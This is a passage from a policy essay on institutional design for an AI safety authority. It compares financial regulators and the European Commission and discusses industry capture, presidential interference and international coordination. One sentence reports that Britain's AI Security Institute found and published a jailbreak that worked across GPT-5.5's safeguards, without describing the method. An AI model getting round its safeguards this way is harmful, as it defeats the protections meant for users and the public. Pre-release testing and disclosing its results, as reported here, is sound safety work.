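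| Gadinis's board, if it copied accounting | A foundation, with a veto for regulators | The foundation | The foundation | None; auditors check compliance | None needed without a power to block |
| The three bills | *President appoints the Commerce Secretary, with the Senate's consent* | *President, at will* | *Congress* | Yes; MONITOR requires approval before release | *Courts* |
| European Commission | National governments and the European Parliament | Parliament can remove all members together; the Commission's president or the EU's top court can remove one | EU budget | Can restrict or withdraw a model | EU courts |

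The Commission's members are much better protected from national governments than an American regulator would be from the president. EU treaties forbid them to take instructions from any government. But they also negotiate trade agreements and want AI companies to invest in Europe. Tucker recommends that an agency with several missions give each one to a separate committee, but the AI Office is a department of the Commission, so the leaders who want investment can also influence enforcement.

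### Capture by industry

Regulators can come to serve the companies they oversee, a problem known as capture. The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry-funded AI testing to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid for ratings of their own bonds. FINRA tries to prevent capture by giving public representatives a majority on its board, but their interests can shift towards the industry's over time.

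Credit rating agencies competed for customers, who could switch to a more lenient agency, but a single authority funded by a compulsory levy would not have to compete. Leniency is a greater risk under the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts if developers can choose their own verifiers, and under the SI Force's order to hire auditors. In 2000, the energy company Enron, whose accounts turned out to be fraudulent, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Congress could instead have the regulator assign verifiers and bar them from selling developers anything else.

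Lawfare's *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* accepts more industry involvement. It would give each developer a board seat alongside independent directors and let companies lend staff to the committees that write audit rules. Industry funding would let the body pay market wages. The article argues that companies already influence policy through hidden lobbying, so a formal role would at least be public. That is a fair argument for letting developers give evidence, but it does not explain why they need votes. The Council on Foreign Relations would use industry money only for shared testing equipment and fund the standards from other sources.

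Developers can also weaken an authority before it exists. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. A company that favours regulation may still want a regulator that would rarely stop its own launches.

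The right to appeal can favour developers too. A developer can show a court what it lost when the authority blocked its model, but people whom an approved model might harm usually cannot show a loss, because the harm has not happened yet. If only developers can appeal, an authority that wants to stay out of court will approve launches it has doubts about. Congress could let state attorneys general challenge approvals.

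### Capture by the White House

Governments nearly always press central banks for looser policy. A president might press a safety authority in either direction, for example to approve a favoured company's model and delay a critic's. Anthropic and OpenAI complained that the government's demands in the summer of 2026 were excessive for the safety problems it had identified. They had an interest in saying so, but without published standards outsiders could not easily tell whether they were right.

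In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". After the Slaughter ruling, a president with that view can fire a commissioner who disagrees. The SEC would do little to protect a FINRA-style body from the president, since its own commissioners probably have no more protection than Slaughter had.

Tucker argues on constitutional grounds that elected leaders should not control the creation of money, because they could use inflation to raise funds without asking the legislature for taxes. A president who could secretly decide who gets the most capable AI would similarly have a power that Congress never voted on. Tucker's rules for overrides would help. The law should state when a president may overrule the authority and require the president to report each case to Congress. A president could still fire the authority's members instead,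 but would then have to explain why the legal procedure was not good enough.

### Different rules in different countries

A country with an independent central bank gets most of the benefit of low inflation itself, even if its neighbours have high inflation, but a country with a strict AI safety authority may lose business to others and still suffer from a dangerous model released abroad. The European Commission can keep a model off the European market, but if the developer expects only a fifth of its sales there, it may still find it worthwhile to launch the model elsewhere.

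Hassabis wants the United States to take the first step by building a body with international reach. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that allies such as Britain, South Korea and Japan would accept an American, industry-funded body as a judge of international standards. They might trust it even less if the White House controlled it.

Banking offers another model, in which the Basel Committee sets standards for how much capital banks should hold and each country's own supervisor applies them. Mehta proposes something similar for AI, with a common format for reporting dangers and agreements between countries to recognise one another's work. Countries could begin by sharing test results. Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release, found a jailbreak that worked across the model's safeguards, and published the result. Regulators elsewhere could use the finding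 without giving Britain any power over their decisions.

Shared tests would not stop a government from ignoring a bad result to help its own companies. Basel's standards also depend on national enforcement, but countries can pressure one another by restricting foreign banks that do not meet them. Governments could similarly bar models that failed the shared tests from their markets. That would pressure a developer that wanted to sell abroad, but not one that used its most dangerous model only in its own country.
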